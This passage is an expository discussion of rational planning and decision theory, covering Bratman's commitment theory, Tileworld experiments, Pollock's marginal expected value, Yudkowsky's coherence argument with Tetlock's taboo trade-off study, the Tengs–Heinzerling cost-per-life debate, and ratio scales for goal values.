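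No override can get all six cases right. An agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would already know the answer, and might as well accept the new option without deliberating. The designer therefore has to settle for a rule that works well on balance. Rosie should usually reconsider replacing a tube if tubes are expensive, but stick with the replacement she brought if one is much like another. Making her less cautious reduces wasted thought but increases the risk that she will miss a worthwhile change, and the reverse is also true. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the threshold when it notices too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it after too many missed opportunities.

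### The Tileworld experiments

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described the Tileworld, a simulation they built to test designs of this kind. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and taking tiles to holes, and earns points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in 1991. They varied how far an agent followed a plan before reconsidering, how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the agent's score as a share of the points available. Agents that stuck to their plans generally scored better when planning was slow. When planning was quick and the world changed fast, agents that reconsidered often could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had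 appeared.

Martha Pollack then repeated the test in a more complex world. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, she explains that the original Tileworld gave agents little to deliberate about, since they had only one kind of goal and earned the same points however they filled a hole. In the new version, tiles and holes had shapes, and filling a hole with a matching tile earned more points. Agents could also build stockpiles of tiles and had to refuel. Carrying more tiles saved trips but burned fuel faster.

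The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed. Pollack ran each combination 51 times, for 80,000 simulated ticks, where one tick is the time an agent takes to move one space. She measured effectiveness, an adjusted version of the agent's score.

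More committed agents tended to do better, except at the high and low ends of the range, where changes in commitment made no difference. The table compares the most and least committed agents at six of the 11 rates of change. The *t* statistic is the difference between their average scores divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance.

| Rate of change | *t* | Statistically significant? |
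|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | no |
| 5 | 3.15 | yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | yes |
| 50 | 2.26 | yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | no |

A high *t* means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small. Pollack describes the differences as "not enormous". The most committed agent had the higher average at every rate, and its advantage was greatest at moderate rates. In the slowest world, scores varied too much between runs for the difference to be clear, because a lucky agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly every task.

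Pollack attributes the peak to two effects that grow as the world speeds up. When little happens, the agent has time to think about each new option, so ignoring some of them helps little. As options arrive faster, the agent loses more by stopping to think, and commitment helps more. But the agent can also finish a smaller share of its tasks in a faster world, so missing an opportunity does more harm. Eventually this second effect reduces the advantage of commitment.

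These results support sticking to plans in a fairly busy world where thinking is slow, but they don't establish how often the aid team should reconsider its plan for the afternoon. The Tileworld is deliberately artificial. It also leaves out the hardest part of the team's problem, deciding how much everything is worth, because the experimenter sets the points.

### Judging a plan by what it adds

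The philosopher John Pollock (not to be confused with Martha Pollack) also holds that agents should judge new options against the plans they already have, but he still gives them numerical values. *Against Optimality* starts from the standard practice of choosing single actions by their expected value. Suppose you have to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once could damage the springs, but it may still have a higher expected value than carrying either alone. If there is time, it is best to make two trips. Comparing single trips never yields this answer, so Pollock concludes that agents must often choose between plans rather than single actions.

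Pollock argues that choosing the plan with the highest expected value also fails, because plans differ in scope. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either Office 1, which is worth 10, or Office 2, which is worth 8. The robot could also recharge its battery, which is worth 5. The plan "deliver to Office 2, then recharge" is worth 13, so it beats "deliver to Office 1". But "deliver to Office 1, then recharge" is worth 15, and adding another errand worth 4 to the Office 2 plan brings that plan to 17. Adding an unrelated errand to a rival plan can nearly always give it the higher value. If a plan is acceptable only when no competitor has a higher value, the robot should adopt none of them.

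Banning plans that combine unrelated errands would not help, since making the two trips with the gold and the silver is such a plan. The robot could avoid the problem by comparing only complete plans for the rest of its existence, which leave no room for additions. But an agent that distinguishes situations by just 300 yes-or-no properties would have to provide for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

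Plans also affect each other's value. Recharging a battery is worth less if the robot is about to replace it. A plan that needs a truck takes longer if another plan has left the truck on the far side of town. A new plan can also ruin an old one, and the new plan's expected value, calculated on its own, does not include that loss.

Pollock therefore proposes to merge all the plans that an agent has adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan", M. The value of a new plan P is the difference it makes to M:

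MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M).

If the robot already intends to recharge, its master plan has an expected value (EV) of 5. Adding the delivery to Office 1 raises the EV to 15, so that delivery has a marginal expected value (MEV) of 10. Adding the delivery to Office 2 instead raises the EV to 13, for an MEV of 8. Both values in each subtraction include the recharge, so it no longer distorts the comparison.

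Sometimes an agent has to drop one plan to make room for another. A driver who finds cheaper petrol should replace the planned stop, because he can fill the truck's tank only once. Pollock's final rule therefore applies to any change, including one that deletes some plans and adds others. The agent should make the change if it raises the expected value of the master plan.

For the aid team, this can make a promise matter more than its own price suggests. With the promise priced at $300, Plan C is worth $2,100 and Plan A $2,050, so a team that had adopted A should switch. But suppose the team also has a plan, worth $400, to drive a patient to hospital in the same car at 18:30. The master plan is then worth $2,450 with Plan A but only $2,100 with Plan C, because under C the car is still out at 18:30. Switching would therefore lose $350.

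Pollock rejects only ranking plans by their separate expected values. He still assigns a numerical utility to each outcome and multiplies it by a probability. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 2003) also revises how agents should calculate those probabilities, so that they count only what an action causes, but it keeps the utilities in the formula. His theory therefore does not support avoiding assigning numerical values to goals.

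Pollock's rule also protects existing plans less than Bratman's theory does. It requires an agent to make any change it finds that has positive marginal value, however small the gain. Pollock contrasts this with Simon's satisficing, under which he thinks an agent would be content with any plan that reaches the threshold, even after discovering a better one. That is fair to the simplest version of Simon's theory, but not to the version in which the threshold changes.

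Recalculating the whole master plan for every errand would be impractical, so Pollock lets the agent assume that the values of two plans add up unless it has a reason to think the plans interact. The agent then looks for specific interference, such as two plans that need the same truck, and tries to fix it with a small change, perhaps by doing things in a different order. Pollock admits that nobody yet knows whether a computer can find such interference efficiently.

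John Horty and Martha Pollack applied a similar subtraction to costs in 2001, within Bratman's framework. They define an option's cost as the cost of carrying it out together with the agent's existing plans, minus the cost of those plans alone. Suppose the aid team has adopted Plan A, which costs $100, and someone asks it to take letters to the same village. A separate trip would cost $40, but the team can take the letters along for an extra $2, so the option's cost is $2. Existing plans can also make an option more expensive. If the letters are for a different village and the team's car is already in use, the team may have to hire another car. If its plans are only partly worked out, the team may be able to estimate only a range for these costs.

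### Saved effort or sunk cost?

A utility theorist can object that having committed to a plan gives no extra reason to continue it. Suppose the aid team is an hour into Plan A when another plan begins to look attractive. If continuing has the higher expected utility once the team counts the time and effort of reconsidering, utility theory already recommends it. Otherwise, a team that continues seems to be making the sunk-cost error of treating money or effort it cannot recover as a reason to carry on, as people do when they sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

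Some apparent cases of the error are harmless. After an hour's driving, the team is closer to the village and can finish Plan A in two more hours instead of three. It can count the shorter remaining journey in the plan's favour without giving any weight to the hour it has spent.

Bratman answers the rest of the objection by evaluating habits before single decisions. A habit of reconsidering plans, or of not reconsidering them, is reasonable if it serves the agent well over time. Sticking to a plan without reconsidering it is reasonable if it comes from such a habit, even if reconsidering would have turned out better on this occasion. This justification does not depend on the time or money already spent.

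Bratman calls his version of this two-level approach "restricted" because it covers only people who leave a question closed. Someone who has reopened the question and concluded that another plan is better cannot defend the old plan by pointing to the habit. This restriction largely avoids an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, that it is irrational to follow a generally useful rule when you can see that breaking it would do more good. Bratman prefers the restricted version as an account of rationality for people, but suggests that an unrestricted one may suit designers of artificial planners better.

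The reply answers the charge of sunk costs better than the charge that commitment only saves effort, because the habits still have to be justified by their consequences. But Bratman holds in *Rational Planning Agency* that plans also help people organise their lives over time and with each other. Even a team that could deliberate instantly would have a reason not to keep changing its return time, since the people at home are making arrangements around 18:00. A utility theorist can count their convenience too, and would then agree with Bratman about what the team should do.

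The remaining difference is who does the weighing, and when. Rosie does not compare the benefit of a better tube with the time spent thinking about it, but her designer must do so, at least roughly, to set her override. The aid team must make this comparison for itself. If it decides at noon to reconsider its promise only when lives are in danger, it judges that no smaller gain is worth reopening the question. It can make that judgement once, without assigning a number to the pump's value, and need not repeat it each time the phone rings.

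## The exchange-rate argument

The aid team has few chances to be inconsistent in a single afternoon, so suppose it goes out every day and always promises to be home by 18:00. On Monday, it pays $600 for a boat that gets it back in time. On Thursday, it could keep its promise by paying $200 for a toll road, but it doesn't, and comes home late. If it had refused the boat and paid the toll, it would still have kept one of the two promises and would have $400 more. As long as the two promises matter equally, the team doesn't need to know what a promise is worth to see that this would have been better.

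The exchange-rate argument generalises this case. It has four premises:

1. The agent wants several things, and more of each is better.
2. It makes many choices that draw on the same resources, and it can move those resources from one choice to another.
3. If it gives up one thing for another at different rates in different choices, it can rearrange its resources to get more of something it wants and no less of anything else.
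4. An agent that could have done this has chosen badly.

An agent that chooses well must therefore trade at a consistent rate. This is a problem for scoring plans by separate targets or filters, because those methods don't ensure that the rate stays the same from one choice to the next.

### Yudkowsky's hospital

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, sets the argument in a hospital in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An administrator called Robert has $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. For $10,000, he can train nurses in hygiene and save an expected 100 lives. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save three lives, and a $1 million liver transplant would save a boy called Johnny. The cost per life is therefore $100, about $33,000 and $1 million, respectively. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert does not care about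 money and only wants to save as many lives as possible.

Yudkowsky argues that if Robert succeeds, he will behave like someone who has put a price on a life. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more. If no price fits his choices, he must have paid more for a life in one place than he refused to pay in another, so he could have saved more lives with the same money.

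Suppose one programme saves a life for each extra $10 million and another saves one for each extra $1 million. Moving $10 million from the expensive programme to the cheap one loses one life and saves ten. Robert can see that this is an improvement without deciding how much money a life is worth, because he is comparing lives with lives.

The gain from such moves usually shrinks as Robert makes more of them. Suppose, using invented formulas, that spending x million dollars saves 2√x lives in surgery and 4√x in screening. An extra million then saves about 1/√x lives in surgery and 2/√x in screening. These gains are equal when he spends four times as much on screening as on surgery, and at that point he cannot save more lives by moving money. With $125 million, he spends $25 million on surgery and $100 million on screening, and saves 50 lives. An extra million would save about a fifth of a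 life in either programme, so his choices imply a price of $5 million per life. With $500 million, he would spend $100 million on surgery and $400 million on screening, and save 100 lives. The implied price would rise to $10 million per life because he would have used up the cheaper ways to save lives, not because he valued life more.

Yudkowsky then extends the argument to agents who want several kinds of thing. Robert may think that saving a 10-year-old is worth as much as saving five 70-year-olds, in which case he no longer wants to maximise the number of lives. But suppose he gives up eight older patients to save two children in one ward, and gives up two children to save four older patients in another. He has saved as many children as he would have without either trade, and four fewer older people. This is a loss however much more he values children. Yudkowsky gives a similar example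 about Alice, who trades eight apples for two oranges and then trades two oranges for five apples. (Philosophers use related series of losing trades, called money pumps, to argue against incomplete preferences.)

### What people thought of Robert

Yudkowsky took Robert and Johnny from an experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). The psychologists studied how people react to threats to "sacred values", which a community treats as too important to compare with ordinary ones. They call a choice between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a life and money, a taboo trade-off. A choice between two sacred values, such as two people's lives, is a tragic trade-off.

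Each of the 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert. In the taboo versions, he could save five-year-old Johnny or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. The participants rated his decision and their feelings about it on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined several of these ratings into a score for moral outrage.

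| Robert's choice | After a quick decision | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over other hospital needs | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Other hospital needs over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Yudkowsky oversimplifies when he says the main result was that most subjects got angry at Robert "for even considering the question". Participants were angriest when Robert kept the money and least angry when he quickly decided to save Johnny. Thinking for a long time did count against him, and it more than doubled the outrage when he went on to save Johnny. But when he had to choose between two boys, thinking for a long time made participants less angry.

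These ratings measure what people think of someone who weighs a life against money. They do not show how the same people would spend a hospital's budget, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people's actual choices may contradict what they say about sacred values. The story also mentions equipment and doctors but not the patients they would save, who are essential to Yudkowsky's argument. Including them would make the taboo trade-off look more like a tragic one. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that asking people to think of counterexamples to their own refusals to make trade-offs had some effect on those refusals.

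One could still reject Yudkowsky's argument by claiming that lives and money are incomparable, but this would not help Johnny, as Baron (1988) points out in *Utility, exchange, and commensurability*. If nobody can compare a life with $1 million, Robert can't justify buying the liver by saying that the life is worth more. Giving life strict priority over money doesn't justify it either, because the money could save other patients. Robert would need a reason to put Johnny ahead of them, such as a special duty to a child already on his waiting list.

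### Weights that come after the choice

A more general result covers any number of goods. Write a combination of goods as a list of amounts, (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ). A combination is efficient if no attainable combination has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. Suppose that the attainable combinations form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two attainable combinations is also attainable. For example, if a charity can either vaccinate 1,000 people or repair ten pumps, it can also vaccinate 500 people and repair five pumps. Then for every efficient combination there are weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative and at least one of them positive, for which that combination has the highest attainable value of

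w₁·y₁ + w₂·y₂ + … + wₙ·yₙ.

In other words, every efficient choice maximises some weighted sum.

A graph shows why this is true for two goods. The horizontal axis shows the amount of one good, the vertical axis shows the amount of the other, and a point marks the agent's efficient choice. The attainable combinations form a convex region, which means its edge has no dents. The combinations with more of both goods form a second convex region, above and to the right of the point. None of these is attainable, because the choice is efficient. A straight line can always be drawn between two convex regions that do not overlap. This line passes through the chosen point, and its slope gives the ratio of the weights. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the second region, so neither weight is negative.

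The theorem starts from a choice and gives weights that fit it, whether or not the agent had those weights beforehand. The team in the goal-programming example can vaccinate 20 people an hour and takes five hours to repair a pump. In a year of 2,000 working hours, it can vaccinate 40,000 people, repair 400 pumps, or do some of each. If the health ministry asks for 30,000 vaccinations and the team spends the rest of its time on pumps, it repairs 100 of them. This result is efficient, and the weights that fit it are 1 for a vaccination and 100 for a pump. If the ministry asks for 10,000 vaccinations instead, the team repairs 300 pumps, and the same weights fit.

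The ratio of 100 to 1 reflects how long each job takes. It does not show how much the team cares about clean water or whether a pump is actually worth 100 times as much as a vaccination. The team also could not have used the weights to decide what to do, because every full year's work scores 40,000, whatever the mix of pumps and vaccinations.

Sometimes many different weights fit the same choices. Yudkowsky gives an example in which Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with no options in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. Yudkowsky says that the argument does not show that Robert has a price in mind. Robert might consider it taboo to think of one, and just rearrange his spending until he can find no way to save more lives.

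Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared the costs and benefits of 57 lifesaving programmes and found that the monetary value they gave to averting a death usually did not change their policy conclusions, as long as it stayed within a broad range.

A weight can also be zero. Suppose a team gives vaccinations strict priority, so that it turns down its first pump repair even if the repair would reduce vaccinations only slightly. Its choice can still be efficient, but the only weights that fit may give pump repairs zero weight. The team then has no finite rate at which it exchanges vaccinations for pump repairs, even though its choice maximises a weighted sum.

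### The cost of a year of life

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates of what it costs to save lives in the United States. They found estimates for 587 interventions, some never implemented, including medical treatments, safety measures and pollution controls. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 per year of life saved.

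In 1996, Tengs and John Graham estimated what this spread costs in lives, using 185 interventions for which they had national data. Tengs summarised the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank. The 185 interventions cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. If the country had spent the same money on the most cost-effective ones, it would have saved about 1,230,000. Tengs and Graham put the difference at 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as it did and $31.1 billion a year. (This is more than the original cost, which is possible because some interventions save money overall.)

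One of the report's examples resembles Robert's choice between two programmes. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would cover the 20 per cent of black newborns who were not being screened, and would save 192 years of life. The plant workers would lose about three days of life in total.

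The report also shows that the implied price depends on the budget. To save as many years of life as possible with $21.4 billion, the country would have to fund every intervention that cost up to about $600,000 per year of life. With a smaller budget, it might stop at $100,000. Both cutoffs would be efficient, and Tengs says the choice between them depends on how much people are willing to pay for a year of life.

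In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) challenged the estimate of 60,200 lives. Ninety of the 185 interventions were environmental measures, and the EPA had implemented only 11 of them. But Tengs had told a Senate committee that the study assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185. The study must therefore have assumed that at least 59 measures the EPA never implemented were at least partly in place. If nobody was spending money on those measures, there was no money to move elsewhere to save lives. Tengs replied that experts she had consulted said some firms might have adopted such measures voluntarily. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (Heinzerling, 2002), Heinzerling called this a questionable assumption for controls that cost millions of dollars per life, and complained that Tengs still had not said which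 measures it covered.

Heinzerling also found that the study listed some measures more than once, including emission controls at phosphorus plants, which appear five times. The study counted only years of life, leaving out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and it discounted future years by 5 per cent a year. The discounting weighs heavily against measures to prevent cancer, which often develops decades after exposure.

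She also objected to how people used the figure. Graham called the existing pattern of spending the "statistical murder" of about 60,000 Americans a year, and many people took this as an accusation against government regulation. But more than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and moving money between the EPA's own programmes would have produced less than 2 per cent of it. Tengs also rejected this use of the research, telling the senators that the papers "are simply not focussed on the EPA". In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) described the main result more modestly, as showing that moving resources to more cost-effective interventions could save additional lives for the same money.

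That more modest claim is plausible even if the figure of 60,200 is far too high, because the gap between $236 and $5.4 million leaves room for large errors. But Heinzerling's criticisms show that unequal prices per year of life can be consistent. A pollution control may also prevent asthma and protect a river. Someone who gives consistent weights to lives, asthma and rivers would pay more per year of life for the pollution control than for a screening programme. Moving the money to screening would save more lives, but it would give up some of the asthma prevention and river protection that they also want.

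No single agent controls the $21.4 billion, either. Factory owners pay for many emission controls, while hospitals and insurers pay for much of the screening. The country could save more lives by moving money between them, but if a factory owner pays for a filter and an insurer refuses to pay for a test, neither is being inconsistent.

Adding more goods to the list protects an agent from the charge of inconsistency, but it also makes the argument harder to apply. If Robert cares about loyalty to patients already on his waiting list, buying Johnny's liver may be an efficient use of $1 million. If he can also cite the hospital's reputation and the morale of its surgeons, an observer will struggle to find any spending pattern that is worse in every respect than an alternative. It would still be a mistake for him to sacrifice a life for loyalty in one case and refuse a better trade between the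 two in the next, but the observer would have to measure loyalty to detect this.

### Lumpy options and all-or-nothing goals

The argument also requires resources and options to come in pieces small enough to rearrange. Yudkowsky accepts part of this point. With $100 million, Robert cannot buy an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, although it costs only $2,000 per life. If he has $4 million left, he may have to spend it on saving eight lives because he cannot afford an option that saves 15 for $5 million. Yudkowsky thinks Robert still behaves as if he had a consistent price, because he buys the best options he can afford.

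This is not always true. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options, none of which he can buy in part:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ambulances | $6 million | 12 | $500,000 |
| Burns unit | $5 million | 9 | $556,000 |
| Stroke unit | $5 million | 9 | $556,000 |

He can afford either the ambulances alone, which would save 12 lives, or both units, which would save 18, so he should buy the units. This means paying $556,000 per life for each unit while turning down the ambulances at $500,000 per life. These choices don't fit any single price per life, even though he couldn't save more lives by spending the money differently.

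The problem is smaller when each option takes up only a small part of the budget. Suppose Robert buys the options in order, starting with the lowest cost per life saved, and stops when he cannot afford the next one. He falls short of the best possible result by fewer lives than that next option would have saved. For a hospital with hundreds of small options, using a single price per life saves nearly as many lives as the best plan.

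All-or-nothing goals cause a similar problem. Suppose the aid team has ten hours in an area with two broken pumps. The team can vaccinate 20 people an hour. The small pump takes five hours to repair and would supply 60 people, and the large pump takes ten hours and would supply 200. A half-repaired pump supplies nobody. The table shows three plans and their scores when a person with clean water counts half as much as, the same as, or twice as much as a vaccinated person.

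| Plan | Vaccinated | Clean water | Half | Same | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate all day | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Vaccinate, then repair small pump | 100 | 60 | 130 | 160 | 220 |
| Repair large pump | 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The middle plan is efficient, because any plan that vaccinates more people supplies fewer with water, and any plan that supplies more vaccinates fewer. But no weights give it the highest score. If a person with clean water counts w times as much as a person vaccinated, the plan scores 100 + 60w. That is at least as high as the score for vaccinating all day only if w is at least 1.67, and at least as high as the score for repairing the large pump only if w is at most 0.71. The theorem fails here because the large pump supplies no one until it is finished. If half the work on it supplied half the people, the team could vaccinate 100 people and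 supply 100 with water, which would be better than the middle plan.

A team might reasonably choose the middle plan, for example because it set a target of at least 50 people for each service and only the middle plan meets both targets. A utility theorist can also represent this choice, but not with a fixed exchange rate. If the team's utility is the sum of the square roots of the numbers of people who get each service, the middle plan scores 17.7 and the others score 14.1. The first people to get each service add more utility than later ones, so the exchange rate changes with the amounts.

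The exchange-rate argument applies again when the choice is repeated. If the team has to plan two days in similar areas, choosing the middle plan twice vaccinates 200 people and supplies 120 with water. Vaccinating all day in one area and repairing the large pump in the other vaccinates 200 and supplies 200. Choosing the middle plan twice is therefore inefficient, even though the plan is efficient for a single day. If the team has only one day, tossing a coin between those two extreme plans vaccinates 100 people and supplies 100 on average, but whichever plan is chosen, one of the two services reaches nobody.

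### Efficient choices without a fixed price

The argument makes a good case that an agent should efficiently use the resources it can move between choices. It makes a much weaker case that the agent must have fixed exchange rates between all the things it wants. This matters for goal scoring because an agent can be efficient by setting targets for a whole group of choices instead of for each one.

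Suppose the aid team works five days a week and wants to keep at least three of its promises to be home by 18:00. The cost of keeping each promise varies with the day's work. In the first week, the five promises would cost $50, $100, $200, $400 and $600. The team can look at the whole list and keep the cheapest three, for $350 in total. An observer could infer that the team values a promise at between $200 and $400, but the team only had to decide how many promises to keep and sort the costs.

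A daily spending limit would not have worked as well. If the limit depended on how much cash the team had each morning, the team could easily pay $600 on Monday and refuse to pay $200 on Thursday. The separate daily limits would cause this mistake, since a weekly target with the same total budget would avoid it.

In the second week, keeping the five promises would cost $300, $500, $700, $900 and $1,000. The team again keeps the cheapest three and now pays up to $700 for a promise, although it refused to pay $400 for one the week before. If it could carry money over and had known the costs in advance, it could have kept four promises in the first week and two in the second. It would still have kept six and saved $300.

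Whether this is a mistake depends on what the team wants. If it cares only about the number of promises it keeps, it should plan both weeks together, and one price range will then fit all its choices. But if the people at home need the team back on at least three evenings every week, a fourth evening in the first week does not make up for a missing one in the second. The target of three a week is then efficient, even though the team pays $700 to keep a promise in one week and refuses to pay $400 in the other.

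## The ratio-scale argument

A team that keeps its three cheapest promises each week uses only the order of the costs. It makes the same choice whether the fourth promise costs a dollar more than the third or a hundred times as much. According to the ratio-scale argument, this wastes information. Hours and dollars have true zeros, so if one plan needs twice as many hours or dollars as another to achieve the same goals, that ratio stays the same in any units. In a more ambitious version of the argument, the values of goals also have ratios, which would weaken the case for refusing to price them.

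### Twice the cost for the same goal

If two plans differ only in cost, knowing which is cheaper is enough to choose between them. The size of the difference matters when the more expensive plan offers something extra. Suppose the team requires only the vaccines and the pump. The helicopter plan, E, takes five ninths as long as C and costs eleven times as much. Both ratios stay the same if time is measured in minutes and cost in cents, but a rule that compares plans only as "faster" or "more expensive" ignores them.

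But the team can't use these ratios alone to decide whether to take the helicopter, because separate ratio scales for hours and dollars don't set a rate of exchange between the two. Similarly, a buyer who knows that one table is twice as long as another and half as heavy still doesn't know how many kilograms a metre is worth.

Spending twice as much money is not necessarily twice the sacrifice. Rast (2024), in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, treats money as a clear case of a ratio scale, but adds that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more money. For a team with $600 left, spending all of it may be far more than twice as bad as spending $300.

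The team can also use cost ratios without pricing anything, for example by agreeing to pay at most twice the cost of the cheapest plan that passes. That is Plan C, at $450, so the limit is $900, which rules out the helicopter. Unlike a fixed limit, this one grows with the size of the job, but it has the same sharp cut-off.

### Comparing goals by their chances

Suppose the team can have either a 0.3 chance of delivering the vaccines or a 0.6 chance of repairing the pump, and achieves nothing if the attempt fails. If it finds these gambles equally good, then delivering the vaccines is, in a sense, worth twice as much to it as repairing the pump.

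To derive this, let u₁ be the utility of achieving only goal 1, u₂ the utility of achieving only goal 2, and u₀ the utility of achieving neither. One gamble gives a chance p of goal 1, and the other a chance q of goal 2. If the agent values gambles by their expected utility and is indifferent between these two, then

p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₀ = q·u₂ + (1 − q)·u₀.

Subtracting u₀ from both sides leaves

p·(u₁ − u₀) = q·(u₂ − u₀).

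Now define the value of a goal as what it adds to achieving nothing, so that v₁ = u₁ − u₀ and v₂ = u₂ − u₀. Then p·v₁ = q·v₂, and therefore

v₁/v₂ = q/p.

For the team, this is 0.6/0.3 = 2.

The utilities need only an interval scale, since changing their zero or unit doesn't change this ratio. Goal values have a zero because, in the derivation, they are measured from the outcome of achieving nothing.

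Rast thinks that a ratio scale is generally more adequate for expected utility. In his example, two equally good outcomes have a utility of 0 on one scale and 32 on another. One has a 0.1 chance of happening and the other a 0.7 chance. Multiplying utility by probability gives 0 for both on the first scale, but 3.2 and 22.4 on the second. The example leaves out what happens if the outcome doesn't occur. Suppose the alternative has a utility of −10 on the first scale, and so 22 on the second. The expected utilities are then −9 and −3 on the first scale, and 23 and 29 on the second. The second option is 6 higher on both scales, so an interval scale is enough.

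### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the agent values gambles by expected utility. If so, a team that is indifferent between a 0.3 chance of the vaccines and a 0.6 chance of the pump should stay indifferent when both chances are halved to 0.15 and 0.3. The second assumption is that the team's answer concerns only the two goals. If the vaccine attempt costs $100 and the pump attempt $300, the answer partly reflects how the team values the $200 difference.

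The agent must also have a point of indifference. A team that gives the vaccines strict priority may prefer any chance of delivering them, however small, to a certainty of repairing the pump. No value of q then makes the team indifferent between the gambles, so there is no ratio to find. Another team, offered a 0.3 chance of delivering the vaccines, might prefer the pump if the chance of repairing it is above 0.8, prefer the vaccines if that chance is below 0.4, and be unsure in between. Its preferences place the ratio between 1.33 and 2.67 but don't determine an exact value.

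Finally, using the ratio elsewhere requires assuming that goal values stay the same when the context changes or the agent meets other goals. The team can test this by considering a gamble on both goals. If the vaccines are worth 1, the pump is worth 0.5 and the values add up, achieving both is worth 1.5. A 0.4 chance of both should then be as good as a 0.6 chance of the vaccines alone. But suppose the clinic needs clean water to run a vaccination session, and the team is indifferent between a 0.3 chance of both and a 0.6 chance of the vaccines alone. Achieving both is then worth 2. The vaccines add 1 when the pump is broken and 1.5 when it works, so no single ratio describes the two goals. Krantz and Kunreuther's travellers would also give different ratios in different places, because they care more about calming their nerves at an airport than at a grocery store.

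Even if every assumption holds, a ratio of 2 between the vaccines and the pump doesn't determine what either is worth in dollars. To find a price, the team has to answer another question, such as how much it would pay for a 0.3 chance of the vaccines. If it would pay at most $600, and each dollar matters equally, the vaccines are worth $2,000. This exchange rate comes from the team's answer, and the team could not have derived it from the fact that dollars have a true zero.

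Rast discusses several arguments for putting "better than" on an interval or ratio scale. One is that multiplying values by probabilities would otherwise make no sense. He calls this a fallacious appeal to consequences, since a scale's usefulness is no evidence that it exists. Someone choosing bathroom tiles can say how many times more one costs than another, but may only be able to rank their looks. Researchers can elicit numbers from such a person, but Rast doubts that the numbers always correspond to anything beyond the ranking. He also doubts that anyone could literally mean that democracy is 1.38 times better than oligarchy.

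He shows that "twice as good" can have a meaning based on ranks alone. If four phones rank a, b, c, d from best to worst, they score 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a is twice as good as c. But if the shop adds a fifth, worse phone, a scores 5 and c scores 3, and a is no longer twice as good. A ratio that depends on which other phones the shop stocks would be a poor basis for prices.

The strength of the ratio-scale argument therefore depends on the agent. If a team merely ranks its goals, it loses information about ratios only when its answers about gambles are stable enough to define those ratios.

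### Adding up marks

A separate argument about measurement applies to frameworks that mark how well a plan meets each goal and then add up the marks. Suppose a plan can do poorly, fairly or well on each of two goals, for marks of 1, 2 or 3. One plan gets (1, 3) and another gets (2, 2), so they tie at 4. The tie depends on the number assigned to doing well.

| Mark for doing well | Total for poor and well | Total for fair and fair | Better plan |
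|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 10 | 11 | 4 | poor and well |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | fair and fair |

All three versions put the levels in the same order, so if the marks are only ordinal, the totals mean nothing.

Putting each goal on its own interval scale doesn't solve the problem. Doubling every mark for the second goal is then a permissible change of unit, but it changes the two plans' marks to (1, 6) and (2, 4), and their totals to 7 and 6. Adding a constant to every mark for one goal would be harmless, because it raises every plan's total equally. A meaningful sum therefore needs a common unit, which means an exchange rate that sets how many steps on the second goal one step on the first is worth. Goal programming uses such a rate when it adds missed pumps to missed vaccinations.

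### Goal Attainment Scaling

Goal Attainment Scaling is a widely used method that adds marks for different goals. Kiresuk and Sherman devised it at a mental health centre in Minneapolis and described it in *Goal Attainment Scaling* (1968). Patients at the centre had very different problems, so giving everyone the same test meant assessing some people on things unrelated to their reason for coming. Instead, a clinician or committee chose goals for each patient before treatment and described possible results at up to five levels. After a set period, such as a year, a follow-up worker recorded which level the patient had reached.

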